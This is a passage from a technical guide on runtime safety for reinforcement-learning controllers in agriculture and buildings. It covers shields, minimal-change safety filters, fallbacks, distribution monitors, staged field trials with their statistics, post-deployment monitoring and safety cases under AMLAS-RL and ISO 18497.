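Engineers normally prove in advance that the fallback is safe, which is difficult if the fallback is itself a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an alternative in which the program keeps calculating safe backup trajectories and can always return to the latest one. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though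 the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### Shields

A *shield* blocks individual actions that would break a requirement written in temporal logic. A program builds the shield from the requirement and a simplified model of the system. For example, the earlier rule requires humidity above 90% to fall below 85% within two hours. Suppose open vents need up to 45 minutes to dry the air.

1. The engineers divide humidity into a few levels and count the 15-minute steps since it passed 90%.
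2. The program works backwards from a violation. If the air is still damp and the vents are still shut after 75 minutes, opening them any later will miss the deadline.
3. The shield leaves the policy free for the first 75 minutes and then allows only actions that open the vents.

If a second rule keeps the vents shut in frost, the program has to find another way to dry the air, such as heating. If there is none, no shield can satisfy both rules, and the team learns about the conflict before installation.

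*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) found that shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in its experiments. The main drawback of shielding is that someone must supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. The model also has a finite number of states, so it is better suited to opening and closing vents than to continuous control such as steering.

### Filters that make the smallest change

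A *safety filter* can adjust an action instead of blocking it. It looks for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_a\|a-a_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}\in\Omega\ \text{for every disturbance}$$

Ω is a set of states from which it is always possible to stay safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls a filter perfect if Ω is as large as possible and the filter leaves every safe action unchanged. Engineers can calculate Ω in advance, define it with a barrier function, or predict ahead at every step. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) notes that prediction needs more computing during operation and that a suitable barrier function is hard to find.

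For the tractor, the filter can be one line of arithmetic. It checks the proposed speed v every Δt = 0.1 seconds, and the tractor must stop m = 1 metre short of a person. The brakes and cameras are those of the operating-limits example, with a delay of τ = 0.5 seconds, braking of b = 2 metres per second every second and a range of 8 metres. All these numbers are illustrations. The filter allows v if

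$$v\,\Delta t+\frac{v^2}{2b}\le d-v_{\text{now}}\,\tau-m$$

The right-hand side is the distance left once the brakes respond, where d is the gap to the nearest person and v_now is the current speed. When nobody is in view, d is 8 metres, because someone may be standing just out of range.

| Steady speed | Gap at which the filter starts to act |
|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 2.3 m |
| 10 km/h | 4.6 m |
| 15 km/h | 7.8 m |
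| 17 km/h | 9.4 m, beyond the cameras' range |

The filter therefore limits the tractor to 15.2 km/h in clear air. If dust cuts the range to 5 metres, the limit falls to 10.7 km/h, provided that the filter has the updated range.

Suppose the tractor is 4.5 metres from a person and the policy proposes to continue at 10 km/h. The filter lowers this to 9.8 km/h. It keeps lowering the speed as the gap closes, and the tractor stops at least a metre from the person. If the person is walking towards the tractor at 1.5 metres per second, they cover 3 metres in the two seconds it takes to stop, so the filter has to start slowing the tractor when they are 7.6 metres away. To allow for a person approaching like this in clear air, the tractor must stay below 10.5 km/h.

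The calculation depends on accurate inputs, so the team should measure the detection range and the braking delay on the real machine. A tractor moving at 12 km/h needs 4.8 metres to stop, so it will hit a person who steps out of tall maize 4 metres ahead. ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), a stopping and collision-avoidance test for farm robots, requires each robot to pass separate human-detection tests first.

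### An irrigation controller with a fallback

DRLIC, a learned irrigation controller for almond trees, is an example of switching to a fallback in the field. Ding (2023), in *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field*, describes how it decides at 11 o'clock each night how much to water, using soil moisture, the day's weather and the next day's forecast. The soil around the roots should hold between 4.72 and 7.08 inches of water. Trees suffer below the lower limit, and above the upper one the soil holds too little air. The reward is

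$$R=-\sum_i\begin{cases}3(V_i-7.08)+8a_i & \text{if } V_i>7.08\\ 3a_i & \text{if } 4.72<V_i<7.08\\ 10(4.72-V_i)+a_i & \text{if } V_i<4.72\end{cases}$$

V is the water in the soil and a is the irrigation, both in inches, for each region i of the orchard.

This reward has a flaw that a hand-written test would catch. It deducts 3 points per inch of water applied if the soil ends up inside the permitted moisture range, but only 1 point per inch if the soil ends up drier. A controller that applies 0.2 inches loses 0.6 points if the soil ends up just inside the range, but only 0.3 if it ends up 0.01 inches too dry. Ding also chose the weights by searching for those that gave the highest rewards in training, which is risky because smaller penalties raise the reward whatever the policy does.

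Ding estimated that training DRLIC in a real orchard would take 384 years, so its policy trained in a simulator with ten years of weather data, one of them kept for testing. The simulator was a simple equation for the next day's soil water, fitted to two months of measurements. In operation, DRLIC uses the same equation to check each action. If the equation predicts that the soil will be too dry, DRLIC switches for that night to an evapotranspiration rule, which replaces the water the soil and plants lost over the previous day.

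As printed, the safety condition adds up the shortfalls of all regions and counts a surplus as a negative shortfall. If one region is 0.3 inches too dry and another is 0.5 inches above the lower limit, the total looks safe. Checking each region separately would be better. The condition also doesn't cover overwatering.

The field trial lasted 15 days and used six young trees in raised beds, two for each of three methods. DRLIC used 9.52% less water than the evapotranspiration rule and 3.79% less than a controller that reacts to soil sensors. DRLIC's trees stayed above the lower limit, while the sensor-based controller's trees fell below it on four days. DRLIC used the fallback on days 2 and 14, when the wind averaged 7.2 and 11.9 miles per hour, compared with 2.8 on the other days.

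In a simulated season of 246 days, the learned policy alone left soil moisture below the limit on 21 days. With the fallback, soil moisture never fell below the limit, and DRLIC used 10.21% less water than the evapotranspiration rule. Ding attributes the 21 dry days to weather unlike the training data, but the reward, which favors slightly dry soil, may have contributed.

The simulated result is weak evidence that the check works, because the check and the simulated orchard used the same equation. The field trial avoids this problem, but it had only two trees per method, so differences between trees could explain much of the water saving. It also ended long before anyone could measure a harvest.

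### Verifying a robot's safety controller

The safety controller can contain mistakes too. *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) checks one for the strawberry robot with ultraviolet lamps. It starts with a hazard and operability study, in which experts look for ways the robot's work could go wrong. The study produced five requirements, which depend on the person's distance from the robot and whether they have been trained.

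| Zone | Trained person | Untrained person |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Sound an alert | Sound an alert and slow down |
| Yellow | Sound an alert and slow down | Turn off the lamps and stop |
| Red | Turn off the lamps and stop | Turn off the lamps and stop |

The model of the safety controller has one part that passes on detections and three that control the lamps, speed and sound. Each response must finish within two time units of the detection. A model checker compared every possible sequence of events in the model with the sequences that the requirements allow. It also checked that the controller can't get stuck and that the same detection always leads to the same response.

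All the checks passed within seconds, so they found no design faults. The paper says the method helps identify design problems early, but this example doesn't demonstrate that. A useful further test would be to put a deliberate mistake in the model, such as a missing command to turn off the lamps, and see whether the checker finds it.

The proof begins when the detector reports a person, so it doesn't cover detection errors. It also assumes that reports arrive no more than once per time unit. The detector was 94% accurate in laboratory tests, above the 70% that Adam and colleagues required. If it mistakes an untrained visitor in the yellow zone for a trained worker, the robot slows down with its lamps on, as the verified rules require for a trained worker. *Safe-ROS* (2025) verified a safety function for an inspection robot but also left out detection errors, because its model checker couldn't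 handle the probabilities involved in image processing.

Adam and colleagues also ran the safety controller on a real robot in a polytunnel, with simulated ultraviolet treatment. Their method turns the written requirements into programs that monitor the robot as it works.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can also watch for inputs unlike those in training. A simple version measures how far the current inputs x are from the training average μ, taking into account how the inputs normally vary together:

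$$D=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Suppose sunlight and outdoor temperature have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is 2.1. If sunlight is two above and temperature is two below, D is 8.9, although each value on its own is as common as in the first case. A large D may be caused by unusual weather or a broken sensor, and the fallback is a reasonable choice in both cases.

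The difficulty is false alarms. If 0.1% of ordinary inputs exceed the threshold, a greenhouse that checks every 15 minutes has about 35 false alarms a year, each of which might return it to the old rules for a night. A tractor that checks ten times a second has 36 an hour. Limiting it to one false stop in an eight-hour day requires a rate of at most one in 288,000 checks. Waiting for three alarms in a row removes many isolated errors, but it delays braking by another 0.2 seconds.

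Adam and colleagues warn that unnecessary stops reduce output, waste energy and erode trust. A farmer who has lost an afternoon to false alarms may switch the monitor off. Graded responses like the strawberry robot's help, because slowing down for a false alarm disrupts work much less than stopping. Another option is to act earlier and more gently. *How agricultural robots can revolutionise sustainable farming*, a Science Norway opinion piece about the same research group's work, describes monitors that estimate whether a safety rule may soon become impossible to satisfy.

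A monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions can flag harmless ones and miss dangerous ones that look familiar. For example, the heat pulses that chill the greenhouse crop produce ordinary readings at the sensor beside the pipe, so a monitor that uses only that sensor would miss them.

### When stopping does harm

A *fail-stop* system becomes safe by shutting down. Many systems don't, and even those that do may have one part that must keep running.

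| System | Effect of simply stopping | What the fallback must do |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor | Usually safe | Brake and hold the brakes on |
| Strawberry robot | Leaves the lamps on beside a person | Turn off the lamps as well |
| Irrigation valve | May leave the water running | Close the valve |
| CO2 dosing | Safe | Close the valve |
| Greenhouse heating in frost | Freezes the crop | Keep heating |

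DRLIC's valves need one pulse of power to open and another to close, so a power cut during watering would leave them open. Ding gave each valve a battery and a solar panel to prevent this. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so the automatic ground-collision avoidance system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* falls back on a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

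The greenhouse's fallback needs its own power supply and connection to the boiler, as well as its own sensor. Otherwise, the fault that stops the learned controller may stop the fallback too. If the boiler fails, only a person can help. In the example above, a grower who gets an alarm at 8 °C has 45 minutes before the air reaches 5 °C, while an alarm at 12 °C gives them an hour and 45 minutes.

### Training with and without the filter

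A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct. This can cause *chattering*, in which the policy repeatedly pushes the system toward a limit and the filter pushes it back. However, a policy trained with the filter may never learn to stay safe without it.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured both effects on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. Some policies trained without a filter. The others trained with one, started each episode in a safe state, and paid a penalty for corrections:

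$$r'=r-\alpha\,\|a_{\text{policy}}-a_{\text{safe}}\|^2$$

The table gives average returns out of a possible 250, without any penalties.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for each violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
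| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Adding a filter to a policy trained without one reduced its return by about 10%. A policy trained with the filter and a small correction penalty failed badly when the filter was removed. With a strong penalty (α = 10), the policy performed equally well on average without the filter, but its results varied much more. Every type of policy broke the limits at least sometimes when the filter was off, so the filter is still needed even with a strong penalty.

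The best policy trained with a filter scored only 2% higher than the best one trained without. The advantage was clearer during training, when the filter cut violations from 83% of steps to about 0.2%. Each step took about five times as long with the filter, but the policies needed far fewer steps. On a real drone with the filter on, training with the filter and α = 1 gave an average return of 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for training with only a penalty for violations and 264 for training with no filter or penalty.

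Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a perfect filter can reach the same return as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in place. They assume that every episode starts in a safe state and that the system doesn't change over time. Two papers from autumn 2026 also train the policy through the filter. *FAITH* uses no safety term in the task reward, and *Turning Safety into Competence* reports that policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

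But this kind of training doesn't always discourage a policy from relying on the filter. If the tractor policy proposes 15 km/h and the filter lowers it to 9 km/h, the policy gets the same reward as if it had proposed 9 km/h. A collision penalty doesn't help, because the filter prevents the collisions that would trigger it. Relying on the filter would be harmless if the filter were perfect, but a real one depends on cameras that sometimes miss people. It is therefore sensible to add a correction penalty for the tractor, and the team should train and test with the filter that will be on the machine.

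### Counting interventions

The number of interventions shows how much the system's safety depends on the filter. Suppose the tractor's filter fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the policy needs it 50 times a day, the filter will fail about once every 200 days on average. If the policy needs it once a week, the filter will fail about once every 190 years.

The team should record every intervention with the proposed action, the action carried out, the operating conditions and the reason for the change. It can then sort the interventions by condition, as in the audit. DRLIC used its fallback on 2 of 15 nights, both windy, so its training may need more windy weather.

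A low intervention count can also mean that the monitor is missing dangers. A tractor whose cameras can't see people in dust will have no interventions in dust. The team can test for this by sending deliberately unsafe commands to the filter in a simulator, or on a closed track with a dummy in the tractor's path, and checking that the filter corrects every one.

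## Field trials and monitoring in use

A safety filter and a fallback controller make it reasonable to try a learned controller on a real greenhouse or tractor, but not to give it full control on the first day. A careful team gives the controller more authority in stages. Before each stage begins, the team writes down the test the controller must pass to leave that stage. The tests below are examples.

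| Stage | What the learned controller does | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on logs | Computes actions for recorded conditions | No action breaks a limit, and the team can explain every large difference from the old controller |
| Shadow running | Computes actions live while the old controller runs the system | Four weeks with a valid action on time at every step, even when a sensor fails |
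| Advice | Suggests actions that an operator accepts or rejects | The team has resolved every rejection made on safety grounds |
| Limited authority | Acts within a narrow range, at certain hours or in one compartment | Outcomes are no worse than the old controller's by more than an agreed margin, and the filter worked each time |
| Full authority | Acts anywhere within the operating limits | None, because monitoring continues for as long as the controller runs |

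Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a similar sequence for buildings, in which a program at first only monitors, then recommends adjustments, and finally sends setpoints to the existing control system. Owners whose policies restrict automatic control can carry out the recommendations by hand.

Replay and shadow running can reveal missing data, late answers and strange actions, but not whether the actions work, because the old controller is still running the system. If a greenhouse policy proposes short pulses of heat, the plants stay warm during the shadow run whether or not the pulses would be enough, because the old controller is heating them.

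The advice stage suits a greenhouse, where a grower has 15 minutes to consider each action. To test whether the grower is checking the suggestions or just accepting them all, the team can mix in a few deliberately bad ones that the software will refuse to carry out. A tractor corrects its steering many times a second, too often for anyone to approve each correction, so a driver can instead ride along with a stop button while the tractor moves at walking pace in a closed field.

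Passing a stage justifies more exposure but is weak evidence of safety. For example, thirty days without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about one day in ten.

### The DeepMind, Google and Trane cooling trials

The best-documented live trials are now several years old. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, tested a learned controller at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The controller ran the chiller plant, which cools the water that circulates through the buildings.

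The reward was minus the energy the plant used in each five-minute step. Comfort and equipment limits stayed outside the reward as 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. The developers had tried to get penalty values for the measurements from the people responsible, but found it very hard. At each step, the program did the following:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within the action constraints.
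2. Several neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on the constrained measurements.
3. The program discarded combinations that would probably break a constraint, with a wider margin where the networks disagreed.
4. It usually chose the lowest predicted energy use, again counting disagreement against a combination. Occasionally it explored a less certain one to learn more.

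The team had no accurate simulator, so the networks were first trained on less than a year of logs from Trane's rule-based controller. That controller had often used the same settings. The networks could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and the cooling load without using the actions. This made them useless for choosing actions, but ordinary prediction error didn't show the problem.

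The developers found the problem by changing one action in a recorded situation and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers at low load should use more energy than running one. The average error over many such tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model. The developers also cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50. They trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from operation under the old rules.

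Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and the old rules alternated daily, so each ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's effects might linger, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load. The learned controller saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, and met the measurement constraints about as often as the old rules.

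Engineers had tuned the old rules before the trial, so the baseline was strong. But savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, and the trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, so a full year could give a different figure. Savings also grew during the trial. The developers suggest that more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather may have contributed, but the trial design can't separate these effects. Since the networks retrained every day, the percentages come from a series of controllers rather than a single one that another owner could install.

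Much of the work went into practical problems:

- Some constraints contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old rules broke them too.
- Sensors went missing, stuck at one value, jumped or gave impossible readings. Some used different units from the constraints.
- Temperature sensors drifted over time, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them.
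- Dirt gradually made the chillers less efficient until someone cleaned them.
- Engineers changed the software that carried out the controller's commands several times during the trial.
- Chillers could switch on or off at most once every two hours, but the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. Hand-written rules therefore decided how many chillers to run.

### A Swiss office where simulation and reality differed

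Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, tested a controller that ran the cooling valve of one 23-square-metre office in a real building. It improved temperature control by 68% without using more energy. In simulation, it had used 15% less energy than the best rule-based controller and reduced temperature violations by only 20 to 26% compared with three such controllers.

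The simulator predicted the wrong kind of benefit, though the building result is also uncertain. The old rules ran for only six days in late June 2023, while the learned controllers ran from July to late August. In July, an adjustment lowered the temperature of the cooling water and raised the available cooling power from about 600 to 750 watts, so the second learned controller had about a quarter more cooling power than the old rules. The first learned controller ran with the original power, which makes its comparison with the old rules fairer. It had 69% fewer violations and used 9% less cooling than they did.

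To adjust for the weather, Silvestri and colleagues multiplied each day's violations and cooling by

$$\eta_d=\frac{\bar T}{T_d}\cdot\frac{\bar Q}{Q_d}$$

where T is outdoor temperature, Q is sunlight, and the bars mark averages over the trial. This is a crude correction. A day with half the average sunlight has its cooling doubled, although much of an office's heat comes from people, equipment and warm air. The result even depends on the temperature scale. If the average is 20 °C, a 30 °C day gets a factor of 0.67, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit give 0.79.

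The analysis also left out days with at least 2.5 hours of lost connection, when the building's default controller took over. That makes sense for judging the policy, but an owner should also see results that include those days, because the building has to run on them too.

### How much field evidence exists

Wang and Hong found in 2020 that only 11% of 77 studies on reinforcement learning for buildings, or eight or nine studies, had included trials in real buildings (cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues). Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) made a wider count in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* and found that 4% of 2,892 papers on the two methods were field studies.

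In a review of 104 papers, 71% of the field trials were judged to have used protocols that may give unreliable results. In the remaining trials, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, with longer trials counting for more. Only 13 of the papers reported the costs of installing and running the controllers or discussed related challenges, so these savings don't show whether an owner would save money overall.

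In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran each method for a month in the same occupied house in Indiana. They estimate that setting up the learned controller in another house would take about six days of labour, against nine for model predictive control (MPC). The learned controller saved 20.9% of heating energy (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%) and MPC saved 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%). These intervals are too wide to show which method saves more.

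The learned controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, which energy readings alone would not have shown. Part of its saving may therefore have come from making the occupants less comfortable.

Evidence from farms is more limited. The DRLIC irrigation trial was very small, and Bie and colleagues' greenhouse controllers ran only in simulation. The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge provides records from real crops, but it ranks whole teams. A team's high yield may be due to its controller, the people who chose the controller's targets or the greenhouse itself, and each contest has too few teams to separate these causes.

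### Drawing the boundary of a trial

A trial can overstate savings by measuring too small an area. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulates a building in which an advanced controller runs the heating in one quarter of the floor area during a five-day cold spell. Heating that quarter costs $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of $1.83, or 18%. But the cooler rooms draw heat from adjacent rooms, which cost $1.21 more to heat, so the whole building saves only $0.62, or 1.5%.

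When the cost of heat changes slowly and is the same throughout the building, the overestimate as a share of the true saving is

$$e=\frac{U_{12}A_{12}}{U_{10}A_{10}}$$

U is how readily heat passes through a wall, and A is the wall's area. The subscript 12 marks walls shared with the neighbouring zone, and 10 marks walls to the outdoors. If a room has no outside walls, none of its apparent saving is real. None of the 46 commercial trials that covered only part of a building explicitly accounted for heat flow through shared walls.

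The Swiss office had the same weakness. On one hot day, someone opened the door to a cooler neighbouring room, the office temperature dropped, and the controller closed its valve. The cooling from that room didn't count towards the office's total.

Greenhouse compartments share walls too. Suppose a compartment shares 40 square metres of glass with its neighbour and has 300 square metres facing the outdoors. By the formula, a trial that measures only this compartment overstates its heating savings by 13%. If a thermal screen halves the heat loss to the outdoors, the error doubles to 27%. Measuring the heat use of both compartments would reveal the error.

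### Comparing like with like

**Paired compartments.** A grower can run the learned controller in one compartment and the old rules in another, but no two compartments are identical. Suppose compartment A always needs 10% more heat than B, and the learned controller saves 6%. In A, the learned controller seems to use 3.4% more heat than the old rules in B. After a swap, it seems to save 14.5%. The square root of the product of the two heat-use ratios, 1.034 and 0.855, is 0.94, which is the true 6% saving. Running the old rules in both compartments first would also reveal the difference between them.

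**Randomised blocks.** In an invented example, a team tests a learned irrigation controller in an orchard and measures yield in tonnes per hectare. Differences in soil can affect yield more than irrigation does, so the team divides the land into blocks with similar soil and tosses a coin in each to decide which half gets the controller.

| Block | Old rules | Learned controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
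| Sandy slope | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| Upper field | 36 | 37 | 1 |
| Lower field | 42 | 45 | 3 |
| Valley floor | 48 | 50 | 2 |

The average gain is 2 tonnes, and the differences within blocks give a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 3.3. If the team ignored the blocks and compared the plots as two unrelated groups, the interval would be about −12 to 16. Adding blocks would make the result for that summer more precise, but it wouldn't show what happens in a drought.

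Differences in weather can distort the savings measured in a field trial. Suppose the old rules use 100 units of energy on a cool day and 200 on a hot one, while the learned controller uses 90 and 190. If the old rules run on five days of each kind, and the learned controller on eight cool days and two hot ones, their daily averages are 150 and 110, an apparent saving of 27%. Comparing days with similar weather gives savings of 10% on cool days and 5% on hot ones, or about 8% over the ten days the learned controller ran.

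Alternating controllers daily, as in the DeepMind trials, works for outcomes that respond within hours, such as gas use. It can't measure tomato yield, because each fruit develops over weeks and would grow under both controllers. Yield trials need to run each controller in a separate compartment for a whole season.

**Stopping early.** A rule for stopping a trial because of harm should use an independent measure and take effect at once, without waiting for statistical significance. For example, the trial might end if the plants stay below 8 °C for half an hour, or if the tractor passes within 2 metres of a person.

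Stopping a trial early because the results look good needs more caution. If the controllers are equally good and the team tests for a difference at the 5% level at five evenly spaced times, it has about a 14% chance of finding one by luck. Testing at the 1% level each time keeps that chance to 5% or less.

### Monitoring after release

A trial ends, but sensors, equipment and people keep changing. The team therefore needs a record of five things.

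- **Outcomes outside the reward.** For the greenhouse, these include plant temperature, disease and fruit quality, and for the tractor, near misses and crushed plants. Complaints count too, as they did in the Indiana house.
- **Sensors.** Automatic checks can find missing, stuck and impossible readings. Slow drift needs a second measurement. When only one chiller ran at the DeepMind sites, its outlet temperature should have matched that of the common pipe, so a gap revealed drift.
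- **Performance against the baseline.** The team can hand control back to the old rules on a few randomly chosen days each month. *From Data to Valves* (2026), which describes a deployed system for cooling valves, instead uses a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the learned controller. This avoids giving up any days, but the estimate can drift too.
- **Operator overrides.** Each entry needs a reason. A rise suggests that operators have noticed a problem, while a fall to zero may mean that nobody is watching.
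- **Fallback use.** Lost connections became much more common in the last phase of the Swiss trial. If the fallback runs for a fifth of the time, the owner gets at most about four fifths of the expected benefit.

Small, lasting changes are hard to see in daily figures. A *cumulative sum* adds them up:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-0.5)$$

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the day's gas use exceeds the amount expected for the weather, and the alarm sounds when S passes 5. If gas use rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the alarm takes about 10 days on average to sound. An alarm that sounds only when a single day's z exceeds three would take about 44 days. If the daily errors are independent and normally distributed, the cumulative sum gives a false alarm about once in 930 days. False alarms are more frequent when errors persist from day to day.

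### Changes that require a new audit

An audit applies to one policy, on one system, under stated conditions. The team should list in advance which changes end its validity.

| Change | Why the old audit may no longer apply | Where to start again |
|---|---|---|
| Gas or crop price | The policy still makes the old trade-off | Score the policy and the baseline at the new prices |
| New crop | The best climate and the value of growth differ | Rewrite and check the reward |
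| Retrained policy | The new network may behave differently anywhere | Repeat the component audit, known failure cases and proofs |
| Replaced or recalibrated sensor | The policy may have adapted to the old error | Test the inputs and return to shadow running |
| New boiler, brakes or control software | The same command has a different effect | Recalibrate the simulator and the safety filter |
| Wider operating limits | The earlier tests didn't cover the new conditions | Search for failures and return to limited authority |

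The sensor entry is there because repairing a sensor can make control worse. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues report that their controller learned to compensate for some miscalibrated sensors. After a repair, that kind of compensation causes errors until the policy learns again.

Repeating a full audit after every retraining is impractical for controllers that keep learning. The DeepMind system retrained daily, and the one in *From Data to Valves* learns continuously on a device in the building. A team can run automatic tests before each update, as the DeepMind developers did, and schedule full audits at longer intervals.

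Each update should be compared with the last fully audited version, not with the previous day's. If the tests allow a 1% change from the day before, 30 daily updates could all pass while lowering the plant temperature from 18 °C to 13.3 °C. The audited version should also stay installed so the operator can restore it when an update fails.

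## Standards, law and the safety case

The person who has to approve a tractor with a learned controller receives audit reports, test results, proofs and trial records. None of these shows by itself that the tractor is safe, so the safety case combines them into one argument.

A safety case has four parts. The *claim* specifies what is safe, where and to what degree. The *argument* breaks the claim into smaller ones and shows why together they are enough to establish it. The *evidence* supports each smaller claim, and the *assumptions* are what must be true for the evidence to be valid. An assessor needs all four, the exact version of the controller they apply to, and any unfavorable results.

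### A safety case for the tractor

In this illustration, the main claim is that the tractor will hit a person in fewer than one job per million. The claim covers daylight work in gated fields, on slopes below 8 degrees, at up to 10 km/h, or 7 km/h on the steeper of these slopes.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the hazards | Hazard analysis and operating limits | Nobody has missed a serious hazard |
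| The reward doesn't favour endangering people | Reward checks on good and bad trajectories | The bad trajectories include the important ones |
| The policy earns its return in the intended way | Gaming audit, with outcomes measured outside the reward | Those measurements don't share the reward's faults |
| The policy rarely needs the separate brake | Failure search and estimated failure rate | Test conditions match those in use |
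| The braking program brakes whenever it must | Formal proof for every distance and speed | The measured braking delay and detection range are right |
| The separate brake works when the policy fails | Track tests with a dummy, and intervention records | Dust, a power cut or a software fault doesn't stop both |
| All of this stays true on the farm | Staged field trial and monitoring | Someone acts on the alarms |

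The reward checks and the gaming audit support the claim that the policy rarely needs the brake. They also give the assessor more reason to expect the policy to perform as well in use as it did in tests, but they can't show that the tractor is safe.

Splitting the main claim also makes it possible to test. Showing directly that collisions occur in fewer than one job per million would take about 3 million jobs without a collision. The same claim follows if the policy needs the brake in fewer than one job in 1,000 and the brake fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of those cases. Each half would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support it at 95% confidence, which gives at least 90% confidence in the two together. But the brake tests have to reproduce the situations in which the policy goes wrong, such as dust on a slope, because a brake that passes 3,000 tests in clear air may still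 fail in dust.

### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a University of York method for building the part of the safety case that covers the learned component. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and if a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. The method takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, so the hazard analysis has to be right before the team applies it.

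*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method into AMLAS-RL. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to inspect, so the data stage instead produces three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see while they build the controller.

AMLAS-RL covers the reward at several stages, but none requires anyone to score it on good and bad trajectories before training. Developers must record the reward function, and any separate cost function, in the development log. The verification team should use measures other than the reward and look for scenarios that could reveal reward gaming. After installation, the log of erroneous behaviour should cover sequences of states, since gaming may not show in a single step.

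In the paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The printed reward is progress towards the goal minus a cost, but the cost of a collision is −10, so the formula adds 10 points for each collision. Scoring one hand-written crash with the formula would expose the mistake.

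The formulas for the model checker have a similar fault. The number 2 stands for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but the formulas swap them. As printed, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. The results suggest that the programs were correct, but an assessor who received only the documents couldn't tell.

The results also need careful reading.

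| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verification team's 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues treat the first two rows as passes. But with 500 trials, the 95% confidence interval for reaching the goal is about 56.5% to 65.1%, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, so an average can't show that it holds.

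The third row is the best argument for the method because the independent team's targeted tests found a weakness that the random trials had missed. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle needs more work. They have shown the process only in simulation and plan to repeat it with a physical robot.

### Standards for farm machinery

ISO 18497:2024 is the international standard for automated farm machinery, and its fourth part covers verification and validation. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) explains that the standard gives general principles because farm machines and their functions vary too much for one set of detailed rules. Committees are supposed to use these principles to write standards for particular machines, and those standards then take precedence over the general one.

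A manufacturer therefore can't treat part 4 as a test to pass. Its annexes cover the physical properties of people and objects, environmental influences and test objects, followed by about 25 pages of example test procedures. All the annexes are informative, meaning they aren't requirements. The document also excludes machinery made before its publication, according to the scope published by BSI, Britain's standards body.

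None of the standard's clause or annex titles mentions machine learning. Its principles apply to a tractor whether engineers wrote the steering program or trained it, but a team has to decide for itself how many tests a neural network needs and what to repeat after retraining.

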